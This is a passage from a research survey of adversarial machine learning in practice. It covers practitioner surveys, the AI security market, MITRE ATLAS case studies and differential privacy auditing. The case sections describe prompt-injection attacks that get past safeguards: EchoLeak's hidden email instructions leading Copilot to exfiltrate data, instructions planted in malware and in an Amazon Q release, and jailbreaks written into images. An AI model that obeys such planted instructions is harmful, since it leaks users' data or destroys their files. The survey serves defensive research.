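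Even the five cases are doubtful. Two involved driverless cars that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third person wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other two cases were clearer, though neither required gradients or special software. In one, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. In the other, workers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

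About half of the participants rated their risk of an attack over the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high. Before reading the questionnaire's descriptions of attacks, participants listed the most pressing security challenges in their AI work. The researchers counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 52 of data problems such as leaks and the difficulty of sharing data safely.

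Participants then rated how relevant several attacks were to their work, on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". The questionnaire described each attack without naming it. The table compares the average ratings (higher means more relevant) with the choices in the earlier interviews.

| Attack | Times chosen as most harmful, Kumar and colleagues | Average relevance, Grosse and colleagues |
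|---|---|---|
| Poisoning (other than backdoors) | 10 | 2.37 |
| Model extraction | 6 | 1.71 |
| Backdoors | 4 | 1.76 |
| Model inversion | 4 | Not asked |
| Membership inference | 3 | 1.71 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 | 1.99 |

Poisoning comes first in both studies, but the second result is less reliable because the questionnaire always presented the attacks in the same order, starting with poisoning. The average ratings of the real attacks never rise from one question to the next, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that participants were getting tired. Participants did not agree to everything, however, since a made-up attack in which training data deletes the model scored only 0.26.

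The participants' explanations are more informative than their ratings. Participants who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data. One of them used only data from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. Those who worried about membership inference most often mentioned a data breach, while those who worried about model extraction mentioned losing intellectual property and helping competitors. Many participants in effect described a threat model, and some had good reasons to do nothing about a particular attack.

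The study also tests, more directly than any other survey, whether attacks lead firms to adopt defences. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven security measures each participant's organisation used for its AI systems: documentation, guidelines, mitigations, fail-safe plans, human review, incident response and security testing. They then used ordinal regression, a method for outcomes with ordered levels, to estimate how this count varied with four factors at once: the number of past circumventions, the expected risk of an attack, the organisation's size, and how far it had got in putting AI into use.

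Organisations that had suffered more circumventions used more measures (*p* = 0.012), as did those that expected an attack (*p* = 0.013) and those with more AI experience (*p* = 0.004). Organisation size had no detectable link to the number of measures used (*p* = 0.87). Here *p* is the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if none existed.

These correlations fit the idea that attacks prompt defences, but they do not establish it. The measure of past attacks includes every circumvention, but only five of the 24 people who reported one described an attack on machine learning. An organisation that wrote new guidelines after someone stole its computing power to mine cryptocurrency would count as support for the idea. The list of seven measures is just as broad, since documentation counts as much as security testing and none of the measures is a specific technique such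 as adversarial training.

Defences could also lead firms to report more attacks, because security testing and incident response help people notice them. Suppose attackers get past the AI systems of two firms four times each. The firm that tests and monitors its systems notices three of these attacks, and the other notices none. A survey would then link attacks to defences even though both firms had the same number of attacks.

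A third factor could produce the same pattern. Participants who had studied adversarial machine learning reported 3.45 measures on average, compared with 2.72 for the rest. The *p*-value for this difference is 0.0024 in the paper's text but a borderline 0.05 in its appendix. A security-minded employer may hire such people, adopt more measures and recognise more attacks, whether or not the attacks caused the measures. Repeated surveys of the same organisations could at least show whether the attacks or the measures came first.

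Grosse and colleagues recruited participants through their contacts and online communities, including one for users of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. More than a quarter of participants had studied adversarial machine learning, which is unlikely to be typical of the industry. Another 35, about a quarter, were academics without industry experience, and the researchers think this may have made attacks look rarer than they are.

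### Why companies do not adopt defences

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers about what stops them from defending their models. The interviews averaged 80 minutes. The researchers hired participants through the freelancing site Upwork with an advertisement that did not mention security, so people interested in security had no special reason to apply. Nearly half the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence.

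Many participants had never needed to learn about the attacks. They learned what their projects, degrees and compliance courses required, which almost never included adversarial machine learning. Company security training dealt with passwords and phishing. Some came across the subject by chance in a podcast or on social media. Those who looked further found mostly research papers, which several considered hard to understand or apply. Three participants had encountered the subject at university, and each could name a threat but not describe a defence in concrete terms.

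Only one participant, who worked on military intelligence data, recalled a project that explicitly considered attacks on machine learning. Even there, the clients often did not ask for protection, and the participant's team had to convince suppliers that the danger was real. Another participant had taken security courses only because large clients wanted proof that the firm protected data. Client requirements change what engineers learn, but few clients know enough to ask for defences against attacks on machine learning.

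Participants also had trouble judging their own risk. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none monitored a finished model for attacks. This makes the low attack numbers in the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues less reliable, because people who don't look for poisoned data or suspicious queries will rarely have an attack to report. The true number may still be low, since attackers may prefer phishing.

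The remaining barriers were organisational. Machine-learning and security teams seldom talked to each other, and companies had often not decided who was responsible for defending a model. Participants also lacked defences ready for use in a product. Research code that reproduces a paper's result is of limited help to an engineer on a deadline whose manager has asked for better forecasts.

Mink and colleagues tried to identify the range of barriers, not to measure how common each one is. Their participants were young, aged 23 to 37, and freelancers may work in less organised settings than permanent staff at a large bank. But the results agree with the Microsoft interviews, which covered mostly large organisations, so the lack of knowledge is unlikely to be limited to freelancers.

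Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They recruited some of them at a conference in 2023, so some of the evidence may be older than the publication date suggests. Of the eight participants with experience of neural networks, five named poisoning as the most likely kind of attack on them and two named altered inputs. Five of the 12 had found security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects, though this does not mean that anyone had exploited them.

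Kakkad and colleagues found that, among 12 participants, those with a background in security worried more about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. This would help explain why the people who build models seldom defend them. But the evidence is thin, because the sample was small and only one of the three significant links they found in six tests, the one for privacy, would remain significant after a standard correction for running that many tests.

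About two thirds of the professionals thought that security practices would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. This worry is justified for image classifiers trained on attacks, which tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. Firms may therefore reject some defences because they understand that accuracy could fall.

The academic half of the study tested a teaching method and did not survey academics about their fears. Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two security puzzles, one of which involved poisoning the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Nearly all had solved security puzzles before. Nine had learned about attacks on websites that way, but only one about adversarial machine learning. After the exercise, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security.

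### Larger surveys from 2025 and 2026

The British government, which does not sell security products, has run a much larger survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities for it between August and December 2025. The sample represents British businesses in general, most of which are small and build no models of their own.

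About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans. That means about 7% of all businesses had such practices (24% of 31%), while 81% had up-to-date protection against malware.

These figures probably overstate protection against attacks on models. The question covered any risk from using AI, so a rule against pasting client files into a public chatbot would count. In follow-up interviews, organisations talked mostly about whether they could trust AI products and keep control of their data.

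The same survey may help explain why attacks on models have low priority. In the previous year, 38% of businesses had received phishing messages and 12% had seen someone impersonate the business or its staff. The survey did not list attacks on AI models separately, and only 2% of businesses had any type of breach that was not listed. DSIT and the Home Office warn that the survey misses breaches that businesses did not notice or did not want to report. This undercounting is likely to be worse for stolen models and membership inference attacks than for phishing emails, which staff can see in their inboxes.

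For a second government study, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a consultancy questioned 50 firms that sell AI security in the UK, equal to about 45% of the 111 then known. Most sold services such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's system with permission. For AI, this can include attacks on the model itself.

Sellers who saw strong interest from clients most often attributed it to a wish to prevent data breaches. They also frequently mentioned disruption of services, attacks through suppliers, and regulation. Sellers who saw weak interest said that clients did not treat security as a priority, underestimated the danger, or thought their existing measures were enough. The sellers were guessing at other people's motives, and they have an incentive to believe that customers underestimate danger. Some of these answers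 also come from very few firms.

The sellers' answers about their own plans are more reliable. When asked what would lead them to offer more AI security services, 71% said substantially higher demand from clients and 51% said legislation. Many apparently already know how to offer more than their clients want to buy. If so, new attack research would increase supply mainly by changing what clients or lawmakers ask for.

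Price may also hold back demand. In the study, 35% of the AI security services were free, but 37% cost at least £50,000 a year. DSIT concludes that cost is unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That is hard to reconcile with the 37% figure, unless the free services are good enough for a small firm.

### What is on sale

In July 2026 the AI Defense Matrix Catalog, a public list of products for defending AI systems, had 239 entries. Its 48-cell grid has eight rows for the assets a company may need to protect and six columns for the functions in NIST's general cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For example, a filter that blocks hidden instructions in documents belongs in the cell for protecting data at run time.

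Most products occupy several cells, so the grid has many more entries than products. The table shows the four assets with the most entries.

| What the product defends | Entries in the grid |
|---|---|
| Data in use at run time, such as prompts, retrieved documents and an agent's memory | 244 |
| Software that connects and directs agents, including plugins | 212 |
| Agents' identities, passwords and permissions | 142 |
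| The model itself | 116 |

Almost half of the products protect data at run time, more than fall in any other cell. More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Protection has 312 entries and detection has 302, but only nine products offer any response to an attack and only two offer recovery. About a third of all entries describe a function that the product supports but that isn't its main purpose. The counts don't measure how many customers each product has or how well it works.

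The products do not match the fears that practitioners named in the older studies. Practitioners in both the Kumar and Grosse studies ranked poisoning first, but training data is not among the four assets that products cover most, though established data-security companies sell some protection for it. Products cluster instead around the inputs and outputs of models in use, where prompt injection and leaks of confidential data occur.

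The age of the surveys probably explains much of this difference. Neither Kumar nor Grosse asked about prompt injection, which was not yet widely known. Companies also use AI differently now. A firm that trains its own fraud detector has to worry about its training data, while one that uses another company's language model cannot inspect the training data but can filter prompts, check documents and limit what an agent may do.

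The products match the fear of leaks much better. Data problems were the largest group of concerns in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, and the firms that DSIT questioned named data breaches as the main reason for strong interest. Many run-time filters remove personal or confidential details from prompts and replies. These filters are useful even without an attacker, because employees also leak data by accident.

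Which security tools reach the market may depend as much on how easy they are to sell as on what companies fear. A run-time filter resembles the firewalls that companies already buy, and a supplier can add it to a system without retraining the model. Defending against poisoning may require a company to find out where its data came from and who labelled it, which is harder to sell as a product.

The shortage of products for response and recovery is an old problem. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues reported a lack of plans for responding to an attack, methods for investigating a compromised model, and ways to repair one. An engineer they interviewed did not expect any system to be immune but wanted to know the worst possible outcome. Software can do only part of this work, because a person has to decide whether to switch off a fraud detector and how to handle payments in the meantime. A company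 can prepare for these decisions without buying anything, but it first has to decide who is in charge. Many of the participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues did not know who that was.

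## Reported attacks and red-team findings on deployed systems

Few surveyed practitioners could describe an attack on their own models. Public collections of AI attacks contain dozens of cases, but they combine harm done by real attackers, weaknesses that outside researchers demonstrated, and flaws that a firm's own red team found. A demonstration can prove that a product is vulnerable even if nobody has been harmed. Firms usually keep their red teams' findings private.

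### Sorting the ATLAS case studies

The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that began as Microsoft and MITRE's threat matrix, has 68 case studies. MITRE distinguishes incidents from exercises, a label that MITRE (2024) has explained as red teaming or a real-world demonstration. A count of 62 of the 68 entries gives this split:

| Who carried out the attack | Entries |
|---|---|
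| Real attackers | 16 |
| Outside researchers | About 45 |
| A firm testing its own product | At least 1 |

The last two figures are approximate because some researchers in the oldest entries may have been testing their own employer's product. Real attackers account for between 24% and 32% of the catalogue, depending on how the remaining six entries are classified.

Descriptions of ATLAS often miss this distinction. CyberDefenders' glossary page *MITRE ATLAS* calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 68 "real-world case studies". A reader who took either to mean attacks by criminals would overestimate the number of such attacks by a factor of three or four. MITRE (2026) has made this mistake easier to avoid by adding a filter for each technique's maturity, with levels from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized".

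The 16 incidents involve a wide range of methods:

| What the attackers did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Fooled, or offered tools to fool, a check on faces, identity documents or phishing pages | 4 |
| Fed bad data to a system that learned from it | 2 |
| Planted instructions for a language model | 2 |
| Copied a model by querying it | 1 |
| Got round the restrictions on a content generator | 1 |
| Used stolen passwords, malware, unprotected servers or other ordinary hacking | 6 |

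In two of the six ordinary cases, the intruders used a language model as a tool rather than attacking it. In another, thieves used stolen passwords to run expensive models on other people's cloud accounts.

Two frauds against identity checks caused the clearest financial losses. In one, attackers bought personal details and photographs on a black market, turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and showed the videos to a tax authority's face-recognition system. They then opened accounts and sent invoices through them. MITRE puts the losses at more than $77 million. In the other, a man wearing different wigs used forged driving licences and stolen identities to collect at least $3.4 million in Californian unemployment benefits. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

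Neither fraud required any knowledge of machine learning. In the Californian case, the face-matching step correctly matched the selfie to the licence, because both showed the same man in the same wig. The identity service failed because it accepted a forged licence, so adversarial training of the face model would not have helped.

### What the catalogue leaves out

None of the 62 entries concerns membership inference or training data extraction, although Google and IBM built tests for membership inference and European regulators ask for evidence on both attacks. Criminals may have little use for these attacks, or victims may not notice or report them.

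Demonstrations have the opposite bias, because publishing a flaw brings attention to whoever found it. When the security company Trend Micro announced that MITRE had accepted its case study, it noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. Among the 52 newest entries, 39 are exercises, and five of them come from a single security blog, Embrace the Red. The number of exercises therefore depends heavily on how many people look for flaws and want credit for finding them.

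The catalogue more than doubled between mid-2025, when Trend Micro made that remark, and July 2026. This doesn't mean that attacks doubled, because MITRE made it easier to submit cases and moved to monthly releases, and some additions concern old events. For example, a case from December 2024, in which a group sold access to hijacked Microsoft AI accounts, entered the catalogue only in June 2026.

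Calculating a rate from these counts would require knowing how many systems were exposed and how many attacks failed. Sixteen incidents could come from a hundred attempts or from millions. Individual cases are more informative because they show what made an attack possible and how the firm responded.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for people aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay used its conversations as training data, according to MITRE, and a group of users coordinated to exploit this. Tay began posting racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft took it down within 24 hours, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm.

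Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said the company had prepared for abuse of Tay by building filters, running user studies and stress-testing it under various conditions, Neowin reported at the time. He blamed a "critical oversight" for this particular attack and accepted full responsibility, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. The documented harm was the offensive posts and the embarrassment to Microsoft, and the reports mention no financial loss. Microsoft apologised two days after the launch, according to Vanian (2016) in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

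Tay was probably not the main reason Microsoft formed its AI red team two years later. The team's account of its origins in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* does not mention Tay. It traces the team to earlier red-teaming work at the company and lists its first priorities as ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks. Poisoning, the kind of attack used on Tay, would probably have been among those priorities if Tay had been the main reason. There is better evidence that Tay influenced other companies, since people mentioned it in interviews with Kumar and colleagues.

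### Campaigns to copy language models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation, here used for model extraction, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

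MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Most of the exchanges concerned programming and the use of software tools. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also produce. Limiting each account's queries would therefore do little against such a campaign unless the provider could also link the accounts.

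The harm is hard to measure because Anthropic's main figures count exchanges and accounts, which do not show how much the rival models improved or how much revenue Anthropic lost. Some benefit to the rivals is plausible, since training on written solutions transferred most of a model's gain in mathematics in the experiment by Nie and colleagues. In its summary of the case, MITRE also mentions a danger to the public, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against misuse. The summary does not mention any change that Anthropic made in response.

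Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It accuses the three companies of using fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its ban on customers in China.

The evidence for these campaigns comes from Anthropic, which says it was the victim. Its access to its own account records puts it in a good position to detect copying, but it also competes with the companies it accuses. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) notes that the accusation came amid growing concern in the United States about Chinese firms gaining an unfair advantage. The ATLAS entry adds no independent confirmation, because Anthropic's post is its only reference.

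### Copying an email filter

Proofpoint sells a service that filters email for companies. In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, found that the service included its models' scores in the headers of the messages it processed. Headers contain technical details that most people never see, but any recipient can read them.

The researchers sent many emails through the service and recorded the scores. They trained a small neural network to predict one of these scores from the words in a message, which gave them a working copy of that part of the filter. They studied the copy on their own computers to learn which words raised or lowered the score, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter rated more favourably.

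The researchers needed neither the filter's parameters nor its training data, because an ordinary design decision had made its scores visible to anyone. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, attributes it to the same cause and warns that attackers could use the method to deliver malicious emails.

The record of the flaw was published on 30 March 2020 and rated its severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low", according to INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020). None of the public records reports that a criminal exploited the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* lists two advisories from Proofpoint, but the public descriptions don't explain what the company changed. Removing the scores from the headers would have been the obvious remedy, and it requires no knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

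### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a worker's emails and files. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a security research team, reported a serious flaw in it to Microsoft. An attacker only had to send the worker an email with hidden instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot about something else, the assistant could retrieve that email as background material, follow the instructions, collect confidential data and send it to the attacker's server as part of a web address. The worker did not have to open the email or click on anything.

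*EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an attack combined several weaknesses to get past three defences in Microsoft's Copilot: a classifier meant to catch injected prompts, a rule that removed suspicious links, and a restriction on which servers Copilot's pages could contact. One attack on one version of a product is not enough to estimate how often such filters fail, but the case shows that Microsoft had a defence against prompt injection before Aim Labs found the flaw.

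Microsoft finished fixing the Copilot flaw in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and notes that customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it runs the servers and is better placed than anyone else to look for signs of an attack.

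Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considered EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In each, the assistant had access to private data, read text that an attacker could write, and could send data out. A firm can remove any one of these without making the model better at recognising malicious instructions, though this makes the assistant less useful.

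### Prompt injection without a recorded loss

About 25 of the 39 newer exercises in ATLAS involve prompt injection. Only two of the 16 incidents involve planted instructions, and both attempts failed. One was unfinished malware, found in June 2025, that contained a message meant to make AI analysis tools classify the malware as harmless. The message failed on the models the security company Check Point tested.

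In July 2025 somebody used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon's Q programming assistant. The code was meant to start an AI agent and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon unknowingly included the code in an official release and withdrew that version about a week later. According to Amazon, a syntax error had stopped the code from running. This was an ordinary software security failure, since the instructions arrived as part of the program rather than in a document that the assistant read.

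The count includes no recorded loss from prompt injection, in 2026 or earlier. The closest case from 2026 was an exercise that reached real users. In January, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published an add-on with hidden instructions for ClawdBot, a personal AI agent since renamed OpenClaw. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, but a criminal could have installed malware the same way.

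Firms do respond to such demonstrations. In March 2025 Pillar Security showed that attackers could hide instructions for programming assistants in invisible characters. By 1 May GitHub had added a warning for files that contain hidden text. Cursor, which makes another of the affected assistants, replied that users were responsible for the risk. In 2026 Microsoft researchers found that a tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code could leak passwords and keys, and Anthropic blocked the method six days after they reported it. GitHub's warning is a new security feature that clearly originated in outside research, while most of the other responses repaired a single flaw.

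### What Microsoft's red team found

In January 2025, Microsoft's red team published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws eight lessons from testing the company's own products. One is that an attacker doesn't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods take a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give.

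In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the same request appeared as writing on a picture. In another, the team wrote prompts by hand to find out which internal functions an application had, then injected a prompt that made it run a script that sent out private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed the second attack, because it depended on how the application connected its parts.

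Another lesson is that language models amplify existing security risks as well as creating new ones. A video-processing service that used generative AI included an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could reach the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Neither adversarial training nor a prompt filter would have prevented this, because the flaw was in FFmpeg rather than the model.

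The team also found that larger versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 model followed instructions more reliably, which may also make them more susceptible to jailbreaks. It advises developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in that input. Since no defence is perfect, the team wants firms to make attacks cost attackers more than they would gain.

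These lessons come from more than 80 operations, but the team describes only five case studies in detail and gives no success rates for either simple or mathematical methods. The team also prefers simple methods partly as a matter of policy, because it wants to imitate the attackers it considers most likely. A team that gets in with a simple trick has little reason to try a gradient attack as well, so it may never learn what that attack would have revealed.

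### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from academia and industry make the best-known case against the research focus on mathematical attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, then looked at evidence from companies.

A security company gave researchers data from a phishing detector that customers were using. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, most unlike anything in its training data. In a sample of 100 evasive pages, the attackers used old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. According to MITRE, the altered logos evaded the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

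The second example was Facebook's spam filter. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a filter with four layers, only some of which use machine learning. The early layers block high-volume attacks, so few events reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. The filter also does not respond immediately, and spammers may not know which layer stopped them or whether a model was involved. Spammers would therefore struggle to use the black-box methods that work in laboratories, because those methods need an answer to every query.

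The third example was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers who count only queries overlook the attacker's time. They found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three of these gave any cost in money.

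The phishing data have a limitation that favours the paper's conclusion. The 9,000 pages were those the detector was unsure about, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely. They might include gradient attacks that stop as soon as they cross the detector's threshold, but not stronger ones. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients but "we cannot prove it (yet)".

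Later sources add less independent support than they appear to, because they draw on this paper. Microsoft's red team cites it for its lesson about gradients, and MITRE's entry on phishing logos is based on it. Part of the argument in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection systems, is also based on it. The 2026 paper also gives technical reasons. Outsiders can't normally query such a system, and the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

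Proponents of mathematical attacks can accept this evidence about current criminals and still value the attacks as tests. Criminals choose the easiest method that works, so the success of stretched logos mainly shows that detectors are still weak against them. If firms fixed that weakness, some attackers would move on to the next easiest method. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence must hold against future attacks as well as existing ones, and a worst-case test is one way to look for weaknesses before criminals do.

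Attackers may also get similar results without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most successful ones and repeats the process. The paper assumes that this search would otherwise resemble its gradient attack. If so, gradients mostly reduce the number of attempts needed, and a firm that tests with them can quickly find weaknesses that a criminal without them might eventually find. An attacker with a copy of the model, as in the Proofpoint case, could also compute gradients on the copy.

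A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues said that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not optimising an adversarial example. Free attack libraries and AI agents that write code reduce that cost for both testers and criminals.

How much a firm should spend on testing for mathematical attacks depends on what outsiders can do with its product. An image service that returns a score for any picture gives attackers nearly everything they need to automate a search for images that fool it, so its owner has good reason to run that search first. A bank whose fraud detector returns only approvals and refusals would probably gain more from checking for forged documents, leaked passwords and outdated software.

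## Defences with mathematical guarantees and what they cost

A company that tests its models for weaknesses cannot be sure it has found them all, because an attacker may try something new. Some defences come with a proof that covers every attack of a given kind, as long as the system meets the proof's assumptions. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a trained model about one record in its training data. Randomised smoothing guarantees that small changes to an image do not change a classifier's answer. CaMeL, a design for AI agents that Google DeepMind published in 2025, stops text in emails and web pages from determining the agent's actions.

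### Differential privacy

Suppose a bank trains its fraud detector twice, once with a certain payment in the training data and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each dataset can lead to many different models. If both datasets lead to any given model with nearly the same probability, nobody can tell from the finished model whether the payment was there. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

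Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models. Here exp(ε) means 2.718 raised to the power ε.

Epsilon limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 1, adding or removing a record can multiply a probability by at most 2.7, and at ε = 8 by almost 3,000. Delta allows for rare outcomes that break this limit. It should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a method that publishes one randomly chosen record out of a million meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

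The guarantee holds however much computing power the attacker has, even if the attacker also has the model's parameters and supplied all the other training records. It does not hide patterns that many records share. If a detector learns that payments at 3 a.m. are often fraudulent, this affects a customer who pays at 3 a.m. whether or not the training data included that customer's payments.

To turn the definition into a limit on membership inference, let *S* be the set of models for which an attacker would answer "yes, this record was in the training data". The probability of a yes is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the record was there and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not, so

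TPR ≤ exp(ε) · FPR + δ

The same reasoning for the attacker's "no" answers gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − exp(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

*UniAud* (2025), a paper on checking privacy guarantees, includes equivalent forms of both limits. An attack cannot exceed either limit, so the table shows the lower one, for a negligible δ.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
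| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate. At ε = 8, the guarantee places almost no limit on what an attack can find. The attack by Ilić and colleagues found nearly all the fine-tuning records in an unprotected Llama-2 at a 1% false-positive rate.

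### Why a large epsilon may still protect

One pair of ε and δ describes only part of a guarantee. Most private training adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and the same noise also satisfies the definition with a smaller ε and a larger δ. For a method that adds Gaussian noise once, all these pairs together amount to a single limit:

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number μ is the largest effect one record can have, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If a method that adds Gaussian noise has ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, then μ is about 1.2, and the highest possible true-positive rate at 1% false positives is about 13%, not the 99.97% implied by ε and δ alone. Training that picks its records at random follows a different curve, but there too a single ε can make the guarantee look weaker than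 it is. If a firm publishes its noise settings, outsiders can calculate the tighter limit.

The proof also assumes a very strong attacker. In the usual analysis, the attacker sees the model after every step of training and knows every record except the one in question. A chatbot's users see only its answers. Researchers therefore run audits, which attack a privately trained model to find out how much it leaks:

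1. Choose a test record, called a canary.
2. Train many models, half of them with the canary and half without.
3. Run the best available membership inference attack on each model.
4. Compute a lower limit for the true epsilon: ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and the attack detects the canary in 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. The formula gives ln(0.30 / 0.01) = 3.4. But these rates are estimates, and chance can distort them badly. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an attack with one true positive and no false positives, for which the formula gives an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use the low end of a confidence interval for the TPR and the high end for the FPR, which here lowers the result from 3.4 to about 2.7. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the audit would have shown that the claim was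 almost certainly false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* used such an audit to expose a flawed algorithm.

Training thousands of models to audit privacy is too expensive for most firms. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced a method that trains only one. The auditor creates thousands of test examples, called canaries, and includes each in the training data on a coin toss. The auditor then uses the finished model to guess which were included, and may skip hard cases. In one idealised setting, the auditor got 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right, which proved that ε was at least 2.675.

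*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that the lower limits from single-run audits may stay below the true ε however much data the auditor collects. In October 2026, *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* corrected an error in published single-run audits. The auditors had computed a limit for several numbers of guesses and reported the largest, which favours lucky results. For an image classifier with 5,000 canaries, the correction lowered the audited limit by 34% when the theoretical ε was 1 and by 13% when it was 8.

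*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports that audits come close to the theoretical ε when researchers give the attacker all the access that the proof assumes and choose the dataset that leaks most. The theoretical bound is therefore not very loose in the worst case. Any extra protection at a large ε comes mostly from ordinary data and from limits on what real attackers can see, and a firm gives up some of it by publishing its model's parameters. An audit also measures only the attacks the auditor tried, so a good result, like a good score on an adversarial-example test, does not rule out a stronger attack.

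### Training with noise

Abadi and colleagues, who all did the work at Google, developed the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient on a small sample of records and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The private version, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. Pick a random sample of training records, with *L* records on average.
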